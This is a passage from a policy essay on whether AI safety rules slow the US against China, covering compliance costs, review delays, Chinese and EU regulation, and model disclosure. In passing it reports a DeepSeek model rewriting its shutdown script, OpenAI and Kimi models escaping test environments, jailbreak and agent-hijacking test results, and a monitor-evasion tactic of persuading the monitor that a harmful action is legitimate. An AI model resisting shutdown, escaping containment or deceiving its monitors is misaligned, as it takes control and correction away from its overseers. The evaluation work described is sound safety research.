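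### Costs that a budget leaves out

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, the essayist Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's premises but rejects his conclusion. He argues that compliance does the most damage by slowing down everyone else in the company. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but Krishnan thinks it slows the business by much more than that. He accepts that the lawyers may prevent enough harm to justify the delay. He also worries that rules will discourage the young researchers whom AI companies most want to hire. One reader replied that nearly all the strong researchers they knew wanted AI built with care, and that many had moved to Anthropic.

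Krishnan does not say how large the friction is. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and the follower keeps its pace. If rules slow the leader's research by 2.5%, it loses about nine days of its lead each year. A 10% slowdown would erase the lead in five years, and a 25% slowdown would erase it in two. Friction would therefore have to be many times larger than Alexander's 1% or 2% to decide the contest soon. Krishnan writes that most current proposals don't yet seem to have such an effect.

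He has a stronger case if AI begins to speed up its own development, because each month would then bring more progress. In Gan's scenario, the same amount of compute produces research ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the beginning. A month's delay near the end would leave the slower country much further behind in capability than the same delay at the beginning.

The two writers also disagree about what China wants. Alexander expects it to accept somewhat weaker models and to compete by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. Krishnan points out that Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, believes in superintelligence, and that the Chinese government has often moved capital quickly toward new priorities. If China made building the strongest models its main goal, small American delays would matter more than Alexander assumes.

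### What a 30-day review does to a lead

A review can delay the release of a model or the research behind it, and the difference between these two delays is large. The table assumes that a review takes 30 days, the leader releases three models a year, and the follower does not slow down.

| Lead at the start | Lead in released models if each release waits 30 days | Lead after a year if research also stops for each review |
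|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| 6 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 8 months | 7 months | 5 months |

If a rule delays each release by a month but doesn't delay development, the leader's lead shrinks by a month only once, because every later model is also a month late. The company's researchers can use the finished model during the wait, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview. The company loses a month of sales and customer feedback, which may slow later work a little. Rivals must also wait a month longer to distill the new model, so the delay partly affects them too.

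Stopping research sets the leading country back much more because the delays add up. Three stops a year would erase a six-month lead in two years. The loss would be smaller if the follower depended heavily on copying the leader.

The state laws impose neither kind of delay. Any delay would have to come from federal review, such as the scheme Washington introduced in June 2026, or from a company's own caution. In a filing described by Gan, Anthropic told investors that it sometimes delays releases or limits access at first so that its safety measures can keep up. Gan does not say how long these delays last.

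### When safety work takes compute from research

Safety work can also slow research gradually by using chips that would otherwise train stronger models. Gan models one company during an 18-month takeoff period. It begins with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. The speed of capability research rises with the square root of its compute, while the company's total compute doubles every six months. If capability research gets x% of compute throughout, the takeoff lasts

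12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/√(x/50)) months.

Halving capability research to 25% of compute gives 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. Smaller changes cost much less:

- Moving one percentage point of compute from capability to safety research delays the end by 0.11 months, or about three days.
- Doubling safety research from 5% to 10% of compute delays it by 0.6 months.
- Raising safety research to 20% delays it by about two months.

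OpenAI made a pledge of similar size in 2023, promising 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to work on aligning superintelligence. Even a commitment that large would use up only part of a four-to-eight-month lead, if Gan's assumptions about research speed are right.

The company could take the compute from customers instead. In the model, it can then raise safety research from 5% to 14.8% without delaying any capability. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff. If the company does more of this safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% for the same loss to customers. The country keeps its lead in what Anthropic calls intelligence but gives up some adoption and sales.

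Gan also asks whether taking compute for safety work from customers or from capability research would reduce risk with less loss of service to customers. Under the main assumptions, taking it from customers is better until research uses more than 64% of compute. Above that share, taking it from research is better. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went to something other than paying customers, including free users and the company's own use. On that evidence, compute for extra safety work should probably come from capability research, which would cause some delay. But this comparison leaves out the effect of losing the lead. Gan accounts for the foreign rival only with a rule that no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

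### What companies spend

Most figures for the cost of complying with AI laws are forecasts, and some were generated by language models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* asked leading language models how many hours of work a frontier company would need to comply with the RAISE Act. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or about one full-time employee. The estimates predate the final version of the law.

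*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) applied the same method to a proposed federal rule that would have required quarterly reports on advanced models. The government estimated 333 hours per company if the rule covered 15 companies. Three chatbots gave figures from 280 to 1,140 hours, and trade associations called the official number too low. Official estimates have a poor record. Rinehart cites a government review that found one paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

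Even the high forecasts imply small costs for a frontier developer. At $100.61 an hour, the wage that California's economists assumed for lawyers, 2,810 hours cost about $283,000. At $395 an hour, the highest market rate in Rinehart's article, they cost $1.1 million. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure in less than half an hour. The Illinois audits will add to these costs, but they do not begin until 2028, so their price is still unknown.

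Companies spend far more on safety research, most of which no law requires. Gan reports that Anthropic estimated, from best-effort labels, that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool, so it may not have better numbers itself. Compute is also only part of the cost: *Sovereign by necessity?* puts research staff at a quarter to half of the cost of developing a frontier model. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to sort the titles of companies' publications by topic. This measures what companies choose to publish, which may differ a good deal from how their researchers spend their time.

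Safeguards also block some legitimate requests and use computing power of their own. Anthropic measured both effects in a 2025 paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*, on filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The filters raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In January 2026, the company described a newer version that added only about 1%. The earlier overhead was much larger than anything in Alexander's estimate, but it applied to serving customers, not to training. Refusals can also harm some users, such as the security staff at Hugging Face, far more than the average rate indicates.

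No developer seems to have published the most important number, a comparison of its research speed before and after SB 53, so Krishnan's claim about friction remains untested.

### Smaller firms, differing laws and stricter ones

Fixed compliance costs burden small companies most. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the European Union's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or as much as 17% of development costs. That sum is about 17% of the cost of a €2.4 million project but 0.04% of the cost of a €1 billion one.

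The American frontier laws largely avoid this problem. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither the California nor the New York law applies to small developers. The laws cover a company with less than $500 million in revenue only if it trains a model above the computing threshold, and they then impose lighter duties, such as reporting incidents and publishing basic facts about the model.

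Rules for businesses that use AI cost much more in total than rules for frontier developers. Rinehart reports official first-year estimates of $207 million for California's privacy rules on risk assessments and $835 million for those on automated decisions, which could apply to up to 52,326 businesses. By comparison, if 15 frontier developers each spent $1.1 million complying with the RAISE Act, the total would be under $17 million. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess it every year for discrimination. Alexander thinks such rules could discourage people from using AI at all, which would hurt the United States in the area where China is most likely to win. But these rules have little to do with catastrophic risk, so their costs are weak evidence against frontier safety laws.

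Krishnan also objects that every state has different requirements. His examples include laws on discrimination, deepfakes and training data, and laws that require chatbots to identify themselves. The three frontier laws are much more alike. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as "substantially harmonized" and as a national standard in practice. A company can meet most of the requirements by adopting one framework, reporting within 72 hours and completing the Illinois audit. Companies must still make some duplicate filings, such as those on ownership in New York and Illinois, and New York's new oversight office may add further reporting rules.

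His prediction that rules tend to grow has some support. An early version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the auditing industry time to develop, according to a California Assembly analysis. California dropped the requirement, but Illinois adopted one less than a year after SB 53 became law, with audits starting in 2028. New York moved the other way, amending the RAISE Act to cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Alexander adds that modest rules could prevent harsher ones, because governments tend to overreact after a disaster.

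### Can safety work pay for itself?

Some safety work improves the product. Krishnan regards much of it as ordinary engineering, since customers want a model that follows instructions and does not invent facts or flatter them. He thinks Western companies do this better, and that products built on DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi trail their American competitors by more than the underlying models do, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. The much higher revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is consistent with his view, but their models are also more capable, so it is unclear from sales how much customers pay for safety. The popularity of cheap Chinese models on OpenRouter suggests that many software developers care more about price.

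Some rules in older industries helped a market grow. *Regulate or Compete?* (2023) notes that credit card companies used to make customers pay for fraudulent purchases. In 1974 Congress limited how much customers could owe for fraud, which increased trust in cards and gave the companies a reason to detect fraud, including with early neural networks. Car makers often resisted safety requirements that later led to airbags and antilock brakes. These examples were selected because they were successes, and AI companies may already have enough reason to make their products reliable without a law.

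Security rules could benefit the leading country more directly. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights, and Alexander argues that this protection also keeps the weights from Chinese spies. Krishnan replies that companies already guard weights worth billions of dollars and that theft does not seem to explain China's progress. The law's effect is probably modest, because it makes companies publish and follow their own security practices but sets no minimum standard.

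Safety research may also produce methods that make models more capable. In Gan's model, this shortens the delay caused by moving compute into safety, so the leader gives up less. It also brings dangerous capabilities sooner, which is a drawback for anyone who wanted the research to delay them.

Avoiding a disaster may be worth more than any of these gains. Alexander thinks a 1% rise in training costs would probably be worthwhile if it halved the chance of a near-term catastrophe. Whether it would also save money depends on how likely the catastrophe was to begin with. If a disaster would cost the industry a full year's training budget, a rule that costs 1% of that budget breaks even when it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by one percentage point, for example from 2% to 1%.

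## Have countries with stricter rules fallen behind?

China and the European Union both regulate AI more heavily than the United States, which has no general federal AI law, but their records differ. The EU has few frontier developers. China has required a government review before public launch since 2023, yet at least seven Chinese developers make formidable models, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from CNAS, a Washington think tank that considers Chinese AI a security threat.

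China also gained ground while tightening its rules. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs were not happening at home, and many Chinese developers started by building on Meta's open-weight Llama models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. By mid-2026, the best Chinese models trailed American ones by roughly four to eight months. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that review before release "can coexist with a fast-moving industry". How far this applies to American safety rules depends on what the Chinese reviews check.

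### What China requires before launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued most of the binding rules, sometimes jointly with other ministries. Four sets matter most:

- Recommendation algorithms (2021): companies must register algorithms that can sway public opinion, and must protect minors from addictive use.
- Synthetic media (2022): services that generate or alter images, voices and video must label the results.
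- Generative AI (2023): a company must pass a security assessment and file its model with the CAC before offering it to the public. It is also responsible for the model's outputs and training data.
- Labeling (2025): since September 2025, AI-generated content must carry a label.

To file a model, a company first tests it against a technical standard or hires someone to do so. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which runs its own checks and passes the file to the national regulator. A successful model receives a filing number, which the product must display. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 generative models had completed the process by the end of 2025. The generative AI rules took effect in August 2023, so the average is about 25 models a month. The total does not show how long companies waited or how many gave up.

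The filing requirement applies only to services offered to the public in China. A company can train a model, study it and use it internally without filing anything. The review can delay a release but does not stop research, and such a delay adds to a country's lag only once. This may be one reason such a strict system has not held Chinese developers back more visibly.

### Content control and catastrophic risk

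The technical standard behind the reviews lists 31 risks, most of which concern a model's output. They include content that threatens state power or violates "core socialist values", discrimination, violations of privacy or trade secrets, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Under the 2024 version, assessors ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of legitimate ones. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse every question related to politics.

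A model could pass all of this and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a bank's network. American developers' safety frameworks cover those abilities, but the Chinese scores do not measure them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has described the same difference. Foreign evaluations tend to emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, according to a summary of CAICT's report in *AI Safety in China #24* by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization.

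China has therefore shown that AI developers can progress quickly under a demanding review before launch, but it has not shown this for tests of catastrophic risk. The result may carry over, because filtering training data and testing a model against 31 kinds of forbidden content probably take more work than producing the plans and reports that American state laws require.

The Chinese rules do have visible drawbacks. Since July 15, 2026, any platform that hosts humanlike chatbots and has more than 100,000 monthly users has had to submit a security assessment. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all withdrew their tools for creating such chatbots before the deadline, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. In Anthropic's terms, this is a loss of domestic adoption. It has little effect on how capable the companies' best models are.

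Chinese state bodies have slowly started to look beyond content. In mid-2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes mainly represented the country abroad and did not appear equipped to test frontier models. In February 2026, CAICT expanded its safety benchmark to cover frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Another state-led benchmark addresses more ordinary problems such as data leaks and made-up answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

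### What Chinese developers test and publish

Few Chinese developers have published results from safety tests that their government does not require. The research company SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models, and only nine of those results were available by launch day. They found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

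The companies may have run tests and kept the results private. The count also averages 95 models per company, so it must include many small or specialized models that nobody would expect to pose catastrophic risks. A figure for flagship models alone would be more informative. Still, visitors to China's main AI conference in July had a similar impression. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and not as a research priority.

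No Chinese company reached the top three in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which outside experts compare developers' safety practices. But the reviewers praised Chinese companies for several practices that Chinese law requires or national standards encourage. China requires labeling of AI content and incident reporting.

Tests of DeepSeek's models have found large weaknesses. In September 2025, CAISI sent them openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around safeguards. The most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which wants American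 AI to win customers, but several private security companies had found similar weaknesses in an earlier DeepSeek model.

DeepSeek's developers know how to train a model to refuse requests because Chinese law requires them to do so for political content. The gap in CAISI's results suggests that they focused on the refusals regulators were checking.

Chinese testers have found problems too. CAICT examined 15 open-weight coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai and found high risks, but it anonymized most of its results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). In late November 2026, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. It did so in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Open-weight releases come without those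 filters, so the 40% figure is the relevant one for them.

In July, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from its test and reached Hugging Face. A month later, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. These incidents show that neither American nor Chinese developers can reliably contain their models, but they are too few to show whose models are harder to contain.

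If the cost estimates for American companies are roughly right, Chinese developers would have saved too little by skipping this work to explain how they stayed close to the frontier. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October. Alexander's figure of $25 million a year for testing would be about 0.2% of that. The burden would be heavier for a smaller developer, and computing power for tests is scarcer in China. Several people who spoke to the Asia Society's visitors argued that American chip controls undermine safety by leaving Chinese companies with fewer resources for evaluation.

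### The changes of late 2026

Leading Chinese developers began to change their practice in the autumn. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, lists several examples:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.
- DeepSeek hired an outside party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control.
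- Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed.

DeepSeek made the most detailed commitment, publishing a risk management policy on December 3 that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will decide separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights. Before publishing weights, it will test the model without the filters that protect the online service. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek assigns separately for each type of risk.

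| Tier | The model's ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Further analysis of its red lines, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

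This policy measures risk partly against what competitors have already released. That makes sense for judging how much extra harm one more open-weight model could do. But an ability that puts a model in L2 today would put it in L1 as soon as another company released a stronger open-weight model. If every developer used the same rule, each release would lower the requirements for the next one, much as a close rival reduces safety in the race models. The red lines are supposed to prevent this because they do not depend on competitors.

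The committee has at least seven members, mostly from DeepSeek's own management, legal, safety and product teams. Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The record is also only a few months old. Concordia AI monitors frontier models continuously and publishes a newsletter, *AI Safety in China* (2026). Its headlines in May reported better safeguards against misuse but no progress on loss of control. By August, they reported that Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

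### What Chinese bodies say about loss of control

Chinese regulators began writing about loss of control before Chinese companies began testing for it. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. The first version, from September 2024, did not rule out a future AI obtaining resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the second version, from 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. It also warned that people could gain the knowledge to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

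TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) goes further. Its preface warns that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, meaning that it helps to improve itself, and raises the possibility that the technology's speed and direction could exceed what people can foresee and control. A long appendix covers AI agents. But the framework also calls promoting innovation its "first priority" (第一要务), so it does not argue for slower development.

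President Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference in July that AI should "always remain under human control". One reason to take this seriously, Thorbecke suggests, is that a party preoccupied with control has little to gain from machines that escape it. But not all Chinese institutions consider the danger urgent. In its 2025 report, CAICT rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority that warranted long-term monitoring.

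The frameworks are not binding. In an interview published by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng describes version 3.0 as a yardstick regulators can use to judge companies, and expects companies that follow it to gain users' trust. Binding law has changed less. A 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI that promises better risk monitoring, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes commitments by the government and no new duties for developers. Under guidelines from May 2026, developers of AI agents should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behavior, and officials have since announced plans for a broader AI law. Chinese companies currently face stricter rules on what their chatbots say about politics than on whether the chatbots could help with an attack.

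### Europe's rules and its missing developers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is closer to California's law than to China's system, and it does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them, inform the businesses that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also assess and reduce serious risks, test the models against attacks, secure them and report serious incidents. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026.

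Most of the Act's expected costs come from its separate rules on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, lending and education. The EU postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. The duties for general-purpose models did not change. Because of the delay, the high-risk rules cannot have burdened European developers directly so far, though the prospect of them may have discouraged investors.

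At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also told the EU that its digital laws had made it late to the AI race, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who want more regulation in the United States, partly agree. They see Europe's near-absence from the frontier as a warning against over-regulation, and say a shortage of venture capital has made Europe's position worse.

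Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, thinks this gets the causes wrong. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, argues that deeper features of the American legal and economic system explain its lead, and that Europe has not managed to reproduce them:

- A start-up in the United States can reach a huge market under one set of rules, while one in Europe has to deal with many languages and national laws.
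- American founders can raise much more risk capital.
- American bankruptcy law and business culture are more forgiving of failure.
- The United States attracts more talented people from abroad.

The last point fits AI well. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the think tank MacroPolo's finding that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. The timing also supports Bradford's argument. Google, Amazon and Facebook were dominant well before the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018. And the AI Act covers any company that offers models in the EU, so OpenAI and Google have the same duties there as France's Mistral AI. A law that applies equally to all three cannot easily explain why two of them are American, though large companies can more easily absorb the cost of complying.

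European rules may still do harm, and the critics' best evidence comes from the GDPR. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied apps in Google's store and found that about a third of them disappeared after the law took effect, while the number of new ones fell by half. Small apps that depend on user data are very different from frontier models, but the study shows that a digital law can greatly reduce the number of new products.

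Critics can also argue that regulation may have caused some of Europe's capital shortage, since investors put less money into a market if they expect its rules to lower their returns. CERRE's *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026) starts from the complaint that the EU's many rules impose costs on innovators. CERRE is a Brussels research center whose members include Amazon and Microsoft as well as regulators.

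Gilad Abiri, a law professor in China, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that clear rules instead attract investment, because uncertainty about liability deters companies more than known duties do. Much of Abiri's evidence comes from environmental law, including a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato that found generally small effects on competitiveness. However, environmental rules mostly apply to mature industries, where a few months' delay rarely decides who leads. Bradford's explanation for most of the European gap is more convincing than Vance's, but regulation may still have widened the gap somewhat.

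### Why the comparison cannot settle the question

Two or three cases are too few to separate the effect of regulation from the other differences between countries. Compute alone could explain much of the ranking, since all the countries outside the United States and China, including all of Europe, have received only 18% of the compute delivered since 2022. The Chinese government also helps developers by planning where data centers go and holding stakes in leading AI companies, while American export controls limit their supply of chips. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that Chinese developers still relied on Nvidia hardware. China's rules could be slowing developers down while state support speeds them up, and the lag in months would show only the net effect.

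Britain and Japan both chose to regulate AI much less strictly than the EU, yet neither has an independent developer at the frontier. Google DeepMind began in London but has belonged to an American company since 2014. Light regulation alone evidently does not produce frontier developers, although it could still help a country that already has the money, chips and researchers.

The measurements are also too coarse to detect small effects. If China's reviews add a month to its lag, nobody could tell, because different indexes' estimates of the lag vary by more than that. Comparing countries can show that serious regulation isn't always ruinous, but not whether the regulation slows a country slightly or not at all.

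A country's competitive position may also affect how strictly it regulates, since governments that fear falling behind may loosen their rules. In 2023 China's internet regulator, the CAC, softened its draft rules on generative AI after companies and scholars objected, limiting them to services offered to the public and relaxing the demands on training data. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems amid worries about competitiveness.

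Following the same companies before and after a rule takes effect avoids many of these problems. Comparisons of this kind include the withdrawal of chatbot tools in China and the loss of apps under the GDPR, and in both cases the rules harmed particular products. No comparable study exists for a rule that requires frontier developers to test for catastrophic risk. China's planned AI law could make one possible if it extends the reviews from forbidden content to dangerous abilities.

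## Does disclosure give the lead away?

American developers publish much more about the dangers of their models than Chinese developers do, and Chinese engineers can read all of it. Whether this reduces the American lead depends on what each kind of document reveals.

### What a rival can learn

A rival may learn that an ability is possible, how strong it is, or how a developer achieved it. At the extreme, the rival may get a working model. Each of these is worth more to the rival than the one before.

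| Disclosure | What it contains | The most a rival usually learns |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The dangers a company tests for and its planned responses | That the company thinks an ability is possible |
| Incident report | What a model did and which safeguard failed | That an ability is possible |
| Model test report | Scores on tests of ability and safety | How strong the model is |
| Risk report | The company's case that its models are safe enough, including how it monitors them | How strong the models are, with some hints of how the company works |
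| Research paper | A method and its results | How to do it |
| Weights | The trained parameters | The thing itself |

Just knowing that something is possible helps researchers, because they can spend scarce compute on it with less fear of a dead end. Anthropic reports that after it announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese security analyst wrote that "the other side has suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". The announcement gave Chinese developers a target but no explanation of how to reach it.

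The American state laws require safety frameworks, incident reports and basic facts about new models, all of which reveal relatively little. Developers publish papers and weights by choice, usually for scientific or commercial reasons. Many Chinese developers started from Meta's open weights, and probably no safety report has helped a rival as much.

The categories overlap somewhat. A safety paper may describe a training method that also makes models more capable, and a detailed incident report can show attackers how to defeat a safeguard.

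### Distillation and other leaks

A rival that can use a model does not need any of these documents to copy its abilities. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They worked through commercial proxy services, as *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* explains, and each concentrated on particular abilities:

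- DeepSeek had over 150,000 exchanges, aimed at reasoning and at chains of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before it answers.
- Moonshot had over 3.4 million, aimed at reasoning by AI agents, coding and the use of software tools.
- MiniMax had over 13 million, aimed at coding by agents and the coordination of tools.

These counts don't measure how much the companies' models gained, because Anthropic can see the accounts and the requests but not how a rival trained on the answers. The answers would add little to a model's basic training. At 2,000 to 20,000 tokens per exchange, the three campaigns would have produced 33 to 330 billion tokens, or about 0.2% to 2% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. The answers are much more useful late in training, when a developer teaches a model to reason, write code and use tools.

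Anthropic cites two sources to show how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. An article in a Chinese state-owned outlet called it a "back door" that the country's developers depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher said it saves them from building their own data pipelines. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice.

However, the number of exchanges is a poor guide to results. MiniMax collected nearly four times as many as Moonshot, but Moonshot built Kimi K3, the Chinese model that came closest to the frontier in July. The essay *America First* accepts that Kimi K3 borrowed something from American models. It adds that Chinese teams pioneered several techniques now central to American models, and that nobody has a good measure of how much each source contributes.

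The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 may be the best evidence so far. If better American defenses contributed to it, distillation had been saving Z.ai a meaningful amount of time. This is separate from the question of how much Chinese progress would slow if the American frontier slowed.

Keeping quiet about safety would not stop distillation, which requires only access to a model. Some safety measures make distillation harder. A rival cannot query a model that a developer has released only to selected partners, and the account checks that catch hackers can also catch distillers.

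Spies and departing employees can also carry secrets to a rival, regardless of what a company publishes. A spy who steals the weights has the model itself. An employee who changes jobs knows which methods worked and which experiments failed, and that knowledge can save a rival months of compute. Outsiders cannot measure well how much leaks by either route.

### What disclosure brings in return

The clearest benefit of disclosure is that outsiders find mistakes. In October 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the review in detail. Anthropic had concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

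METR also criticized Anthropic's test of whether a model could evade internal monitoring. The test missed tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, which later appeared in real incidents. Anthropic can use this criticism to improve its monitoring, but a rival would learn almost nothing from it about building a stronger model.

In a similar exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They found several. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected working systems, though METR has not verified this.

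Disclosure can help defenders without informing the public. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to fix bugs in Firefox while Anthropic was still restricting access to the model. Mozilla needed early access and technical details, but Anthropic didn't have to give either to everyone.

Governments also learn things they could not easily discover themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The finding prompted calls for new regulation of AI that builds more powerful AI, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

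Governments cannot count on voluntary disclosure, though. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute (Ruberry, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026). Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that both companies would keep new models from the institute. By December 3, the British government was saying in a parliamentary answer that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models" before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

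There is less evidence that disclosure wins public trust. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that responsible practices attract talented people and that other companies then copy the practices to compete for them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice after a few recruits had done so. He is describing his own company's success and offers no figures.

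Amodei also expects other developers to adopt published safety methods. Consistent with his argument, Tencent and DeepSeek introduced tests for frontier risks in the autumn that resemble those American companies had already described publicly. If such methods make Chinese models less likely to cause a cross-border disaster, the United States benefits from having shared them.

### Informing overseers but not rivals

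Most of these benefits require only a few well-informed readers, so a company can often show its evidence to an overseer without publishing it.

A developer can limit what competitors learn by publishing a redacted report and letting outsiders review the full version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined a February 2026 report by Anthropic. The reviewers saw five passages that the public version omitted and a draft of an internal review, and they received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic also gave SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, an unredacted report with 110 pages of extra material and answered over 70 further questions in two months.

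Readers of a redacted report need to know whether the missing parts matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, therefore states that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

Under confidential filing, a company reports to a government that keeps the details private. California takes roughly this approach by requiring companies to submit summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. A legal duty to file is more dependable than a voluntary review, but officials need the expertise to check what they receive and the security to protect it.

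Embedded evaluators see more because they can watch a company build its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models come too late to catch some of the worst problems. The OpenAI model that infiltrated Hugging Face, for example, was still in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator cannot judge by testing the model alone.

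### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

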